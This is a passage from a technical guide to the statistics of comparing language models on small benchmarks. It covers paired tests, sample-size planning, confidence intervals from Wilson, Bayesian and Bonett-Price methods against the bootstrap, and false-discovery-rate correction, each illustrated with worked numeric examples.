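Two researchers could apply different respectable tests to the same 60 items, and one could call A's lead significant while the other calls it non-significant. Their disagreement would be about a convention, and reporting the lead as 15 points, with an interval from about 1 to 29, avoids it. Other interval formulas for paired pass/fail data would put the lower end just below zero, but the practical conclusion would still be that A might be hardly better than B, or better by more than a quarter of the scale.

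The interval also depends on the total number of items, which McNemar's test does not use. If the 14 and 5 wins came from a benchmark of 600 items, the p-values would be the same, but A's lead would be 1.5 points.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* compares an untuned model with one trained by SFT and then DPO, on 50 prompts. One team wrote the prompts and another assessed the answers. The assessors preferred the trained model's answer 20 times and the untuned model's 10 times, and called the rest ties or joint failures. The paper marks this result as significant at the 5% level, but the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.099 and the mid-p version gives 0.071. A one-sided exact test, which counts only splits in the trained model's favour, gives 0.049 and would explain the mark. The trained model leads by 20 percentage points, with an interval from about −1 to +41.

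One-sided tests can be legitimate. Kübler and colleagues use one because they only want to know whether compression made a model worse. But the researcher must choose the direction beforehand, because choosing it after seeing which method scored higher doubles the Type I error rate.

### Graded scores

For scores on a scale, the analyst again takes the difference on each item, averages the differences and applies Miller's formula. Suppose a grader marks the 60 answers from 0 to 10. Method A averages 7.1 with a standard deviation of 2.0, method B averages 6.5 with a standard deviation of 2.2, and their scores correlate at 0.6. An unpaired analysis gives the 0.6-point lead a standard error of 0.38 and an interval from −0.15 to 1.35. In a paired analysis, the variance of the differences is 4.00 + 4.84 − 2 × 0.6 × 2.0 × 2.2 = 3.56, so the standard error is 0.24 and the interval runs from 0.12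 to 1.08. The p-value is about 0.02 with a paired t-test and 0.12 with an unpaired one.

This calculation used only the means, standard deviations and correlation. Miller therefore recommends publishing the correlation between two models' item scores along with the difference, its standard error and its interval. A reader can then check the result without the item-level data.

Kübler and colleagues found that turning graded scores into passes and fails so that McNemar's test applies loses information. They recommend a permutation test. If the two models are interchangeable, each item's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so the analyst flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With 12 items or fewer, evalci goes through every combination of signs. On pass/fail scores this procedure is the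 exact McNemar test. Skewed differences on few items remain a problem, because the permutation test also assumes that gains and losses of the same size are equally likely.

### How many items a comparison needs

The number of items depends on how often the models disagree. For pass/fail scores, $d_i^2$ is 1 on a disagreement and 0 otherwise, so if the models are equally good, the variance of the differences equals the share of items on which they disagree, $p_d$. The standard error of the lead is then $\sqrt{p_d/n}$. To reach 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference $\delta$ must be about 2.80 standard errors, so

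$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,p_d}{\delta^2}.$$

| True difference | 10% disagreement | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 314 | 628 | 942 | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 79 | 157 | 236 | 393 |
| 15 points | – | 70 | 105 | 175 |

The missing entry is impossible because two models cannot differ by 15 points if they disagree on only 10% of items. The lowest possible disagreement is the difference between their pass rates. If their results are unrelated, the expected disagreement is $p_A + p_B - 2p_Ap_B$. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives these two limits for medical tests. For true pass rates of 65% and 50%, the limits are 15% and 50%, so a planner who knows only the pass rates may need anywhere from about 50 to 175 items.

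A and B disagree on 32% of their items. At that rate, detecting a true 15-point difference takes about 110 items with pairing and 167 without. On 60 items, pairing raises the power from 39% to about 54%, so the test would still miss a difference of that size almost half the time.

The best source for $p_d$ is a previous comparison of similar models on the same items. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compiled 1,707 comparisons between language models and their compressed copies. The median disagreement was 12%, and half of the comparisons fell between 6% and 23%. Alignment methods can change behaviour far more than compression does. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, assessors compared the untuned model with the one trained by SFT plus DPO, and preferred one of the two answers on 24% to 86% of prompts, depending on the team and the set of prompts. These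 shares are probably higher than pass/fail scores would give, because assessors can prefer one of two acceptable answers. Even so, a study of alignment methods that assumed Singh's 12% could have several times too few items.

Planning figures are easy to misread, because some authors give the smallest observed lead that would be significant instead of the smallest true difference a study would usually detect. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) reports that, with 25% disagreement, 108 questions can resolve a lead of 9.4 points. A true difference of that size would be significant only about half the time, and 80% power would require a true difference of 13.5 points.

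Repeated answers are another way to gain power. Miller's general formula replaces $p_d$ with

$$\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B},$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance across items of the difference between the models' underlying chances of passing, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances due to luck, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per item. In Miller's example with 198 items, going from one answer per item to ten lowers the detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5, which carry over the slip described above.)

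A non-significant result on too few items does not show that two methods are equally good. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two versions of a video question-answering system that disagreed on 35 of 200 questions and split them 18 to 17. The comparison had 80% power only for differences of at least 8.3 points. Singh proposes that researchers who claim equivalence state a margin in advance and show that the 90% interval lies entirely inside it. With typical disagreement on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, showing equivalence to within 2 points takes about 2,164 items. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance.

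### What pairing has gained in practice

Wang measured how much pairing and repeated answers each contribute. The figures below are for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that solve about half of them:

| Analysis | Lead needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per item | 8 points |
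| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes the noise from item difficulty that the models share, and averaging removes the random variation in single answers. The large gain comes only from combining them, because each leaves the other kind of noise in place. Wang also used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two training procedures that started from the same model. The paired lead was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's scores over five consecutive saved versions of the models raised it to 3.5.

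Across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, Wang found that with one answer per item, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. This rule of thumb means that pairing typically halves the variance of the difference. For A and B, it would predict a standard error of 6 to 6.5 points, slightly less than the actual 7.1. All of Wang's benchmarks score correct answers, so the rule remains to be tested on refusals and other safety behaviour.

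Pairing helps most when the models are nearly identical. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for two models with 50% accuracy that disagree on 10% of items, an unpaired analysis overstates the standard error by a factor of 2.2. Using a paired test on 25,282 items, they found that a compressed model's loss of 0.79 points was highly significant. In Singh's data, pairing reduced the number of items needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark. Since both studies compared models with compressed copies of themselves, their figures are close to a best case for alignment research.

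*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) tested less closely related models. It ran a paired and an unpaired rank test on the same scores for all 1,653 pairs of 58 models, correcting for the number of tests. The paired test found a difference between the models in 54 pairs, leaving about 97% indistinguishable, while the unpaired test found no differences in any pair.

A paired comparison requires item-level results. Chandrahas reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Only the overall scores were public, so the analysis had to be unpaired. A paired analysis might have found some of those three gaps significant.

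### Weak correlation and single training runs

At a correlation of 0.1 between the models' scores, pairing shrinks the standard error by only about 5%. Randomness in the models' answers can by itself keep the correlation low. Suppose two models have the same chance of passing any given item, and that chance is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. With one answer per item, their scores correlate at 0.33, and they disagree on a third of the items, about as often as A and B do. Averaging four answers per item raises the correlation to 0.67.

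Two alignment methods can also change a model's behavior in opposite ways. A benchmark might mix dangerous requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that it should answer. A model that refuses almost everything and a model that refuses almost nothing would disagree on nearly every item. The covariance of their scores would be negative, so the paired interval would be wider than the unpaired one. Separate comparisons for the two kinds of request would be more informative.

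Miller's formula compares two models and treats the items as independent. Grouped items need a different unit of analysis, as *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows for the subjects within MMLU. For three or more methods, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses a mixed model that reduces to Miller's paired formula when there are only two methods.

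Pairing cannot show how retraining the models would change the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that pairing makes the comparison within each run more precise, but only further runs can show how much the result varies between runs.

Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. These pairs produced significant differences more often than chance would predict on one question-answering benchmark, and less often on another. Singh found a similar instability in two methods of compressing models that both rely on a small random sample of text. Drawing a new sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons, even though the compressed models answered the same items every time.

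## Confidence intervals and the bootstrap on few items

Suppose a model passes all 20 items of a small safety test. The standard error is $\sqrt{1 \times 0/20} = 0$, so the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this interval means the model would pass every similar item. Yet a model with a true pass rate of 90% would pass all 20 items about 12% of the time.

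The formula also goes wrong just below a perfect score. With 17, 18 or 19 passes out of 20, the interval extends above 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. Alignment researchers are likely to meet these cases because a safety-trained model may refuse nearly every plainly harmful prompt.

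These faults also lower coverage. A model with a true pass rate of 95% passes all 20 items 36% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. Over all possible outcomes, this "95%" interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 texts and found the same pattern. At high true rates and with fewer than 50 texts, coverage was often under 90% and sometimes 60% or less. Coverage was also erratic and could be much worse for a slightly larger sample.

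### Wilson and Beta intervals

The usual formula computes the standard error from the observed rate. A lucky sample therefore gives both an estimate that is too high and a standard error that is too small. The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that would hold at each possible true rate θ. It includes every θ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate $\hat p$. Solving for the two ends gives

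$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

A Bayesian analyst instead starts with a prior distribution over the true rate and updates it with the data. If the prior is uniform from 0 to 1, the updated distribution after S passes in n items is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S). Its middle 95% is a credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if the prior is right. The Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval includes every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject.

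| Interval | Method A, 39 of 60 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 52.9% to 77.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 52.4% to 75.8% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Beta posterior | 52.3% to 75.9% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 51.6% to 76.9% | 83.2% to 100% |

The choice matters a great deal for the perfect score but hardly at all for method A, because 65% is far from both 0% and 100% and 60 items are enough for the normal approximation.

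The Wilson and Beta methods both in effect add a few extra items to the sample, half of them passes and half failures. Wilson adds about four, and the Beta method with a flat prior adds two. This pulls the estimate slightly towards 50% and keeps the spread above zero. Estimates from small samples are still imprecise with either method. Using a simplified version of Wilson's formula, Anglin calculates that estimating a 90% pass rate to within 5 points either way takes 145 items, and a 70% rate takes 320.

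### How Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals

To measure coverage, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true pass rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to 95% at every size. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never fell below 95%, but the interval was wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

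They repeated the exercise for more complicated data:

- For items in groups, such as several questions about one text, they tested the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends. These gave intervals that were too narrow on small samples. Only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each group had the right coverage throughout.
- For two models on separate items, they recommend drawing from each model's Beta posterior and subtracting. An exact alternative for the odds ratio, Fisher's test, guarantees coverage but gives very wide intervals.
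- For two models on the same items, they built a Bayesian model of the pairing. It gives every item a pair of correlated normal scores, one for each model, and a model passes when its score is positive. The analyst draws 10,000 combinations of two pass rates and a correlation from the prior, weights each by how well it predicts the observed wins, losses and agreements, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted differences.

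The Bayesian approach also gives the probability that one model has a higher true pass rate than the other. With flat priors, this probability would be about 95% in favor of A if A and B had answered separate items.

These simulations favour the Bayesian intervals because the data came from the same priors that the intervals assume, which guarantees that a credible interval has the right average coverage. Wilson's interval has no such advantage, so its good results are stronger evidence. Bowyer and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which true pass rates clustered around 83% while the analysis still assumed a flat prior. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small samples, but the problem soon faded with more data. This result doesn't undermine the recommendation, because intervals that are too wide lead to fewer false claims than intervals that are too narrow.

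### Bootstrapping a paired difference

Many researchers are taught to bootstrap when they distrust a formula. The bootstrap treats the observed items as a stand-in for the larger pool they came from and measures how much the result varies when the analyst draws new sets from them. For the difference between two methods on the same 60 items, the steps are:

1. Make one record per item, containing A's score and B's score. If the models answered each item several times, all those answers go into the item's record.
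2. Draw 60 records at random with replacement. Some items will appear two or three times, and on average 37% will be missing.
3. Compute A's lead on the items drawn.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 leads and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

The bootstrap must resample whole records, because drawing A's scores separately from B's would break the pairing and give the wider, unpaired interval. Drawing single answers would treat ten answers to one item as if they came from ten items.

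In the 60-item example where A alone passes 14 items and B alone passes 5, the bootstrap gives an interval from 1.7 to 28.3 points, or a lead for A of 1 to 17 items. The paired standard error gave almost the same interval, 1.2 to 28.8 points, because for a simple average the bootstrap estimates that same standard error by resampling.

The interval in step 5 is the percentile interval. The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) version cuts at different percentiles. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes a software framework for large evaluations, gives the common view that BCa has better coverage than the percentile method, especially for skewed data. BCa needs two extra numbers. One is $z_0$, which comes from the share of resampled leads that fall below the observed lead and is zero if that share is exactly half. The other is $a$, which measures skewness by leaving out each item in turn.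 The lower cut is then at

$$\Phi\left(z_0+\frac{z_0-1.96}{1-a(z_0-1.96)}\right),$$

where Φ converts a standard normal value into a probability. With $z_0 = a = 0$ this is the usual 2.5%.

This correction can go wrong on pass/fail data because resampled leads often tie with the observed one. In the example, nearly 10% of the resampled leads exactly equal the observed lead, so only about 45% fall below it. BCa counts the shortfall from 50% as bias, although there is none, and moves the interval to roughly 0 to 26.7 points. Switching from the percentile method to BCa would therefore make A's lead non-significant because of ties.

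A smooth bootstrap adds a little random noise to each resampled value, so the resamples are not confined to the few values in the data. This generally widens the interval.

### The evalstats simulations

Arawjo tested all three versions, and about a dozen other intervals, to choose the defaults for evalstats, a Python package for analysing small AI evaluations. The simulations used 15 to 100 items, with scores that were pass/fail, continuous between 0 and 1, or ratings from 1 to 5. They covered pass rates from 2% to 98%, many degrees of correlation between two models, and deliberately difficult cases in which nearly all disagreements favoured one model. For each combination, Arawjo simulated 2,000 data sets for single averages and 300 for paired differences. Arawjo also drew small random subsets from large real benchmarks and treated the result on the full benchmark as the truth.

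The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, in percent.

| Data and interval | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One pass rate, artificial data** | | | | | |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4 | 79.7 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| Wilson | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| **Paired pass/fail, artificial data** | | | | | |
| Percentile bootstrap | 62.9 | 76.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
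| BCa bootstrap | 55.1 | 70.3 | 77.9 | 83.6 | 85.6 |
| Smooth bootstrap | 68.4 | 81.1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Bonett-Price | 99.2 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Bowyer and colleagues' paired method | 98.6 | 98.0 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| **Paired pass/fail, real benchmarks** | | | | | |
| Percentile bootstrap | 83.0 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| Bonett-Price | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.9 | 96.5 | 96.8 |
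| **Paired continuous scores, artificial data** | | | | | |
| Percentile bootstrap | 91.7 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| Logit-t | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.0 | 95.0 |

Arawjo concludes that bootstrap intervals were overconfident nearly everywhere and strongly advises against using them below 100 items. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for a single pass rate, Bonett-Price for paired pass/fail scores and logit-t for continuous scores. The logit-t method computes a t-interval on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1−p)), and converts the ends back, so the interval cannot extend beyond the range of possible scores. For paired differences in ratings from 1 to 5, a Bayesian interval did slightly better than logit-t.

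Some of the results don't support so strong a warning. For paired continuous scores, the percentile bootstrap was within one percentage point of its nominal coverage from 50 items upwards. Arawjo's statement that no bootstrap method reached nominal coverage for paired pass/fail scores, even at 100 items, is true only of the artificial data. On real benchmarks, the percentile interval had 94.9% coverage at 80 items and 95.5% at 100. The artificial averages depend on how many awkward cases the suite contains, and real comparisons seem to contain fewer. At 15 or 30 items, the bootstrap fell short of nominal coverage on both kinds of data.

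### Why the bootstrap fails on paired pass/fail data

The bootstrap can only resample disagreements that are already in the data. In one of Arawjo's awkward cases, models A and B both pass the same 90% of items, B alone passes another 8%, and both fail the rest, so B's true lead is 8 points. A sample of 15 items has a 29% chance of including none that separate the models. When that happens, every resample also shows a tie, and the interval for B's lead runs from 0 to 0.

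Larger samples reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. If one of 50 items separates the models, a resample usually contains that item zero, one or two times, and the percentile interval runs from 0 to 6 points, which still excludes the true difference of 8 points. The chance of drawing at most one separating item among 50 is about 8%, whereas an accurate 95% interval should fall entirely below the true difference only 2.5% of the time.

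The Bonett-Price interval avoids this by adding two imaginary items, one that only A passes and one that only B passes. If A alone passes $n_A$ of $n$ items and B alone passes $n_B$, the formula sets $p_A = (n_A+1)/(n+2)$ and $p_B = (n_B+1)/(n+2)$ and gives

$$p_A-p_B \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A+p_B-(p_A-p_B)^2}{n+2}}.$$

When the two methods agree on all 15 items, the interval runs from −16 to +16 points. With 50 items and one win for B, it extends to a B lead of 8.4 points and includes the true value. In the 60-item example, where A has 14 wins and 5 losses, it runs from 0.5 to 28.5 points, so A's lead is still barely significant.

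A second cause, which affects every kind of score, is that the spread of a small sample is on average slightly smaller than the spread of the pool, and the bootstrap does not correct for this. A t-interval does, by dividing by n − 1 instead of n and replacing 1.96 with a larger number. On 15 items, these two adjustments make the t-interval 13% wider than the percentile interval. Without them, coverage on normally distributed data would be about 92%, close to the 91.7% that Arawjo measured for continuous scores. On 60 items, the t-interval is only about 3% wider.

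Intervals with low coverage can still produce few false positives. In Arawjo's artificial paired pass/fail data, the percentile bootstrap reported a difference between equally good models only 2.3% of the time. When two equally good models happen to agree on every item, the interval runs from 0 to 0, which understates the uncertainty but contains the true difference. The intervals miss the true difference mostly when one model is better. A researcher who bootstraps 30 pass/fail items is therefore less likely to report an improvement that doesn't exist than to be badly wrong about the size of a real one, or to report with confidence that two methods are tied when one is better.

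### Bonett-Price or Bayes

Arawjo makes a weak argument for preferring Bonett-Price to Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method on paired pass/fail data. The argument is that Bonett-Price had better coverage in its worst case (91.7% against 89.0%) and a lower Type I error rate (1.2% against 2.3%). But both error rates are well below the permitted 5%, and the lower one comes with less power, as Bonett-Price detected 20% of the real differences and the Bayesian method detected 24%. On real benchmarks, the two methods scored almost the same on a measure that penalises intervals for being wide and for missing the true value.

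Bowyer and colleagues had found that all the non-Bayesian methods they tried for paired data performed badly on few items, but they did not try Bonett-Price. The two studies therefore agree that the bootstrap and the usual formula perform badly on few items, and the choice between their preferred methods matters little up to 100 items.

Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, a range that Bowyer and colleagues did not simulate. This is probably because fewer of the 10,000 random combinations fit the data well as the number of items grows, so the interval comes to depend on a handful of them. Drawing more combinations should help, but Bonett-Price needs no random draws and can be checked with a calculator.

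### Larger item sets and unusual statistics

Defenders of the bootstrap can point to larger benchmarks, statistics without a simple formula, and data with several levels. On larger benchmarks, the bootstrap works well but seems unnecessary. With a few hundred items, the percentile interval for an average is usually accurate, but it is nearly identical to the interval from the paired standard error. The percentile interval is less reliable when pass rates are close to 0% or 100%. Anglin found that with a true rate of 95%, it rarely reached 95% coverage at any sample size up to 250.

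Statistics without a simple formula are the textbook case for resampling. Take a benchmark that mixes harmful and harmless requests. A researcher might summarise a model's refusals by their F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses (recall) with the share of its refusals that were justified (precision):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

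Anglin tested F1 on data in which only 10% of cases were in the class of interest. With 30 to 100 cases, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 it was still often below 95%. Bowyer and colleagues also found its intervals too narrow for F1. If only ten of a benchmark's 100 requests are harmful, an F1 score for detecting them rests on a small sample of harmful cases.

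Anglin corrects this by adding one imaginary case to each of the four cells (harmful or harmless, refused or answered) before resampling, which brought coverage to about 95% almost everywhere. Bowyer and colleagues correct it with a flat Bayesian prior over the same four cells. The bootstrap therefore remains useful for such statistics, but small samples need added imaginary cases, similar to those in the Wilson and Bonett-Price intervals.

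The odds ratio is worse, because the odds of passing are infinite in any resample that contains no failures. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, some bootstrap intervals for the odds ratio were effectively infinite in width.

### Several answers, several runs

When the data have more than one level, resampling only the lowest level can produce confidence intervals that usually miss the true value. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta show this in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phone apps. Their benchmark has 387 task templates, each of which can appear with different data, colours and starting screens, and the agent attempts each version several times. In a simulation modelled on their results, a bootstrap that resampled only the attempts had 17% coverage. Also resampling the versions raised coverage to 56%, and adding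 the task templates raised it to 95%.

This is strong evidence for including every source of variation, but it comes from hundreds of templates. Anglin's simulation is closer to a small benchmark. It drew 5 to 50 people, each of whom had written several texts, and estimated how often a classifier labelled the texts correctly. For an alignment benchmark, the people correspond to items and the texts to repeated answers. Anglin compared the cluster bootstrap, which resamples people and keeps all their texts, like the five steps above, with the hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples the texts within each person.

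With 20 people and about 30 texts each, and with one imaginary person added as padding, the cluster bootstrap had 91.7% coverage and the hierarchical one 94.7%. With about three texts each, the cluster bootstrap was close to 95% and the hierarchical one too cautious. The hierarchical bootstrap gives wider intervals because it counts some variation twice: a person's average already includes random variation from their particular texts, and resampling the texts adds it again. With 20 people, this extra width offsets the bootstrap's usual tendency to give intervals that are too narrow. The hierarchical bootstrap's good coverage there is therefore partly a coincidence, and may not carry over to benchmarks whose items differ more in difficulty than Anglin's people did.

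A formula does as well as the bootstrap in this case. If the correlation between two answers to the same item is ρ and each item has m answers, then n answers are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones. In the earlier example, where B gave ten answers to each of 60 items and the items ranged evenly in difficulty, ρ is one third, so the 600 answers are worth 150. Anglin puts this number into a Wilson-type interval, with a further reduction when there are few people, and obtained the same 94.7% coverage with 20 people and about 30 texts each.

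For a claim about two training methods, the analyst has to resample training runs as well as items. Suppose methods A and B each have five runs, and all ten resulting models answered the same 60 items. For each repetition, the analyst draws five of A's runs and five of B's with replacement, draws one set of 60 items with replacement, scores every selected run on that set, and computes the difference between the two methods' average scores. Drawing different items for each run would wrongly average out item difficulty, because a hard item is hard for all the runs.

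Neither simulation tests this scheme. D'Oro and colleagues resampled templates, versions and attempts, and Anglin resampled people and texts. In both, each lower-level unit belongs to only one higher-level unit, whereas every training run answers every item. The closest evidence on small numbers of runs comes from Anglin's smaller samples, which went down to five people. With about 30 texts per person and no padding, the cluster bootstrap had less than 90% coverage whenever there were fewer than 20 people.

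With three runs of a single method and so many items that only the variation between runs matters, a bootstrap resample consists entirely of the lowest-scoring run with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, and the same holds for the highest. Both probabilities exceed 2.5%, so the 95% percentile interval extends from the lowest run's score to the highest. It misses the method's true average whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it. If each run is equally likely to fall above or below the average, this happens a quarter of the time, so the interval has only 75% coverage, and adding more items does not improve it.

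## Testing every item separately and correcting for false discoveries

The intervals in the previous section describe an average over items. A language model can answer the same prompt repeatedly, so a researcher can also draw many answers to each item from both models and test whether their pass rates on that item differ. The result is a count, such as "the methods differ on 31 of 50 items".

Fifty tests at the 5% level would give two or three false positives on average even if the models were identical. A common remedy is to control the false discovery rate (FDR). Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. If a procedure flags $R$ items as different and $V$ of them are not, the false discovery proportion is $V/\max(R,1)$. The FDR is the expected value of this proportion over repetitions of the whole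 study.

### The procedure and its guarantee

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the usual method in 1995. For $m$ items and a target rate $q$, normally 5%, the routine is:

1. Draw the same number of answers to every item from each model and grade them.
2. Compute a p-value for each item. Fisher's exact test suits small counts. It takes the total number of passes as given and calculates how often chance would divide them between the two models at least as unevenly.
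3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
4. Find the largest rank $i$ for which $p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}q$.
5. Declare the items at ranks 1 to $i$ different, and report how many there are.

If the p-values are valid and the tests are independent, the FDR is at most $q$ times the share of items that did not change. The FDR is an average over many studies, so the share of false discoveries in any one list can be higher than the bound. If no item changed, every discovery is false, and the bound limits the chance of making any discovery to 5%. No discovery can be false if every item changed, however slightly.

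Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) note in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that the procedure is valid both for independent tests and under positive regression dependence. Roughly, this dependence means that a low p-value on an unchanged item never makes low p-values on other items less likely. For two fixed models whose answers are sampled separately, the tests on different items are independent, because random variation in the answers to one prompt doesn't affect the answers to another. Tests become dependent when comparisons share data, for example when a researcher tests two methods against the same answers from one untrained model.

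A stricter version of the procedure works under any kind of dependence by dividing every threshold by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$. With 50 items this sum is 4.5, so a 5% target behaves like a 1.1% one. Madras and colleagues use an alternative whose guarantee also holds under any dependence. It is based on e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence with an expected value of at most 1 when nothing has changed. On average, it made 36% fewer true discoveries than the same automated searches without any correction.

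### Fifty items, twenty answers each

Take a benchmark of 50 items, 20 answers per item from each model, and a target rate of 5%. On one item, model A passes 10 times out of 20 and model B passes 18 times. Fisher's test gives p = 0.014. Whether the procedure declares this item different depends on the others. Suppose some number of items moved in exactly this way and the rest have p-values well above 0.05:

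| Items that went from 10/20 to 18/20 | Threshold at that rank | Items declared different |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.014 | 14 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 50 |

Among 50 unchanged items, chance alone would produce at most 0.7 p-values this low on average, so a single such item could easily be due to chance. The cutoff falls between 13 and 14 items because 0.7 is 5% of 14 but slightly more than 5% of 13. An item that moved alone would have to go from 10 passes to all 20 (p = 0.0004), because 19 passes gives p = 0.003, which is still too high.

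An item can therefore become significant, or stop being significant, without any new answers to it. Suppose the researcher adds 25 prompts on which the two models plainly differ. The lone item with p = 0.014 now ranks 26th of 75 and has a threshold of 0.017, so it passes. Tests corrected together form a family, and researchers define families differently. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) corrects 408 comparisons together in its main analysis and 22 at a time, within each model, in another. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) corrects in families of 20. A large or small family can be reasonable if the researcher chooses it before seeing the p-values.

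Choosing the family of tests after seeing their results defeats the correction. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applied Benjamini-Hochberg to its 30 headline rejections and left out the marginal cases it had already reported as non-significant. All 30 survived, as results picked for being significant nearly always will. The paper calls the check "a weak sieve in practice" and relies on stricter corrections within each experiment.

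### The count depends on the sampling budget

Now suppose that model A passes every item half the time, while B passes 25 of the items 55% of the time and the other 25 only 45% of the time. Every item has changed by 5 points, and the average has not changed at all. The number of items declared different then depends on how many answers the researcher can afford:

| Answers per item from each model | Average number of items declared different |
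|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 200 | fewer than 1 |
| 1,000 | about 25 |
| 2,000 | about 44 |
| 5,000 | 50 |

All 50 items really did change, so none of these counts includes a false discovery. But the same two models can be reported as differing on none of the 50 items or on all of them, depending on how many answers are sampled. Two different sets of model weights rarely have exactly the same pass rate on any prompt, so with enough answers the test will detect a difference on nearly every item. The same would happen with two training runs of one method that used different seeds.

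For the same reason, the number of flagged items is a poor measure of the size of a change. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested which benchmark items are unusually hard or easy in another language compared with English. It flagged 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, and 31.8% of those in MMLU. Yet the average shift in difficulty was larger on MMLU (1.50 logits) than on MGSM (1.14 logits).

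When there are few answers per item, readers can make the opposite mistake and assume that an item missing from the list did not change. In the 50-item example, a rise from 10 to 16 passes gives p = 0.096 before correction. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a case with about 20 problems per test. A different prompt raised the number of flawed problems that one model rejected from 15 to 18 out of 20. The p-value was 0.38 before correction for 40 tests and 1 afterward, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a 7-point fall to a 37-point rise.

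A better null hypothesis makes the list of flagged items depend less on how many answers the researcher draws. Madras and colleagues define behaviours by thresholds, for example that a model asked to summarise a famous novel exceeds 100 words at most 20% of the time. A researcher comparing two methods could likewise test whether an item's pass rate changed by more than 10 percentage points. An item whose pass rate changed by 5 points would then rarely be flagged, however many answers the researcher drew.

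### Flagged items look more changed than they are

With 20 answers per model, an item can reach p < 0.05 on Fisher's exact test only if the two models' pass counts differ by at least 5, or 25 percentage points. A difference of 5 is enough only when one model always passes or always fails the item. If one model passes 10 times out of 20, the other must pass at least 17 times to be significantly better. So whenever a real difference smaller than 25 points reaches significance, the observed difference overstates its size.

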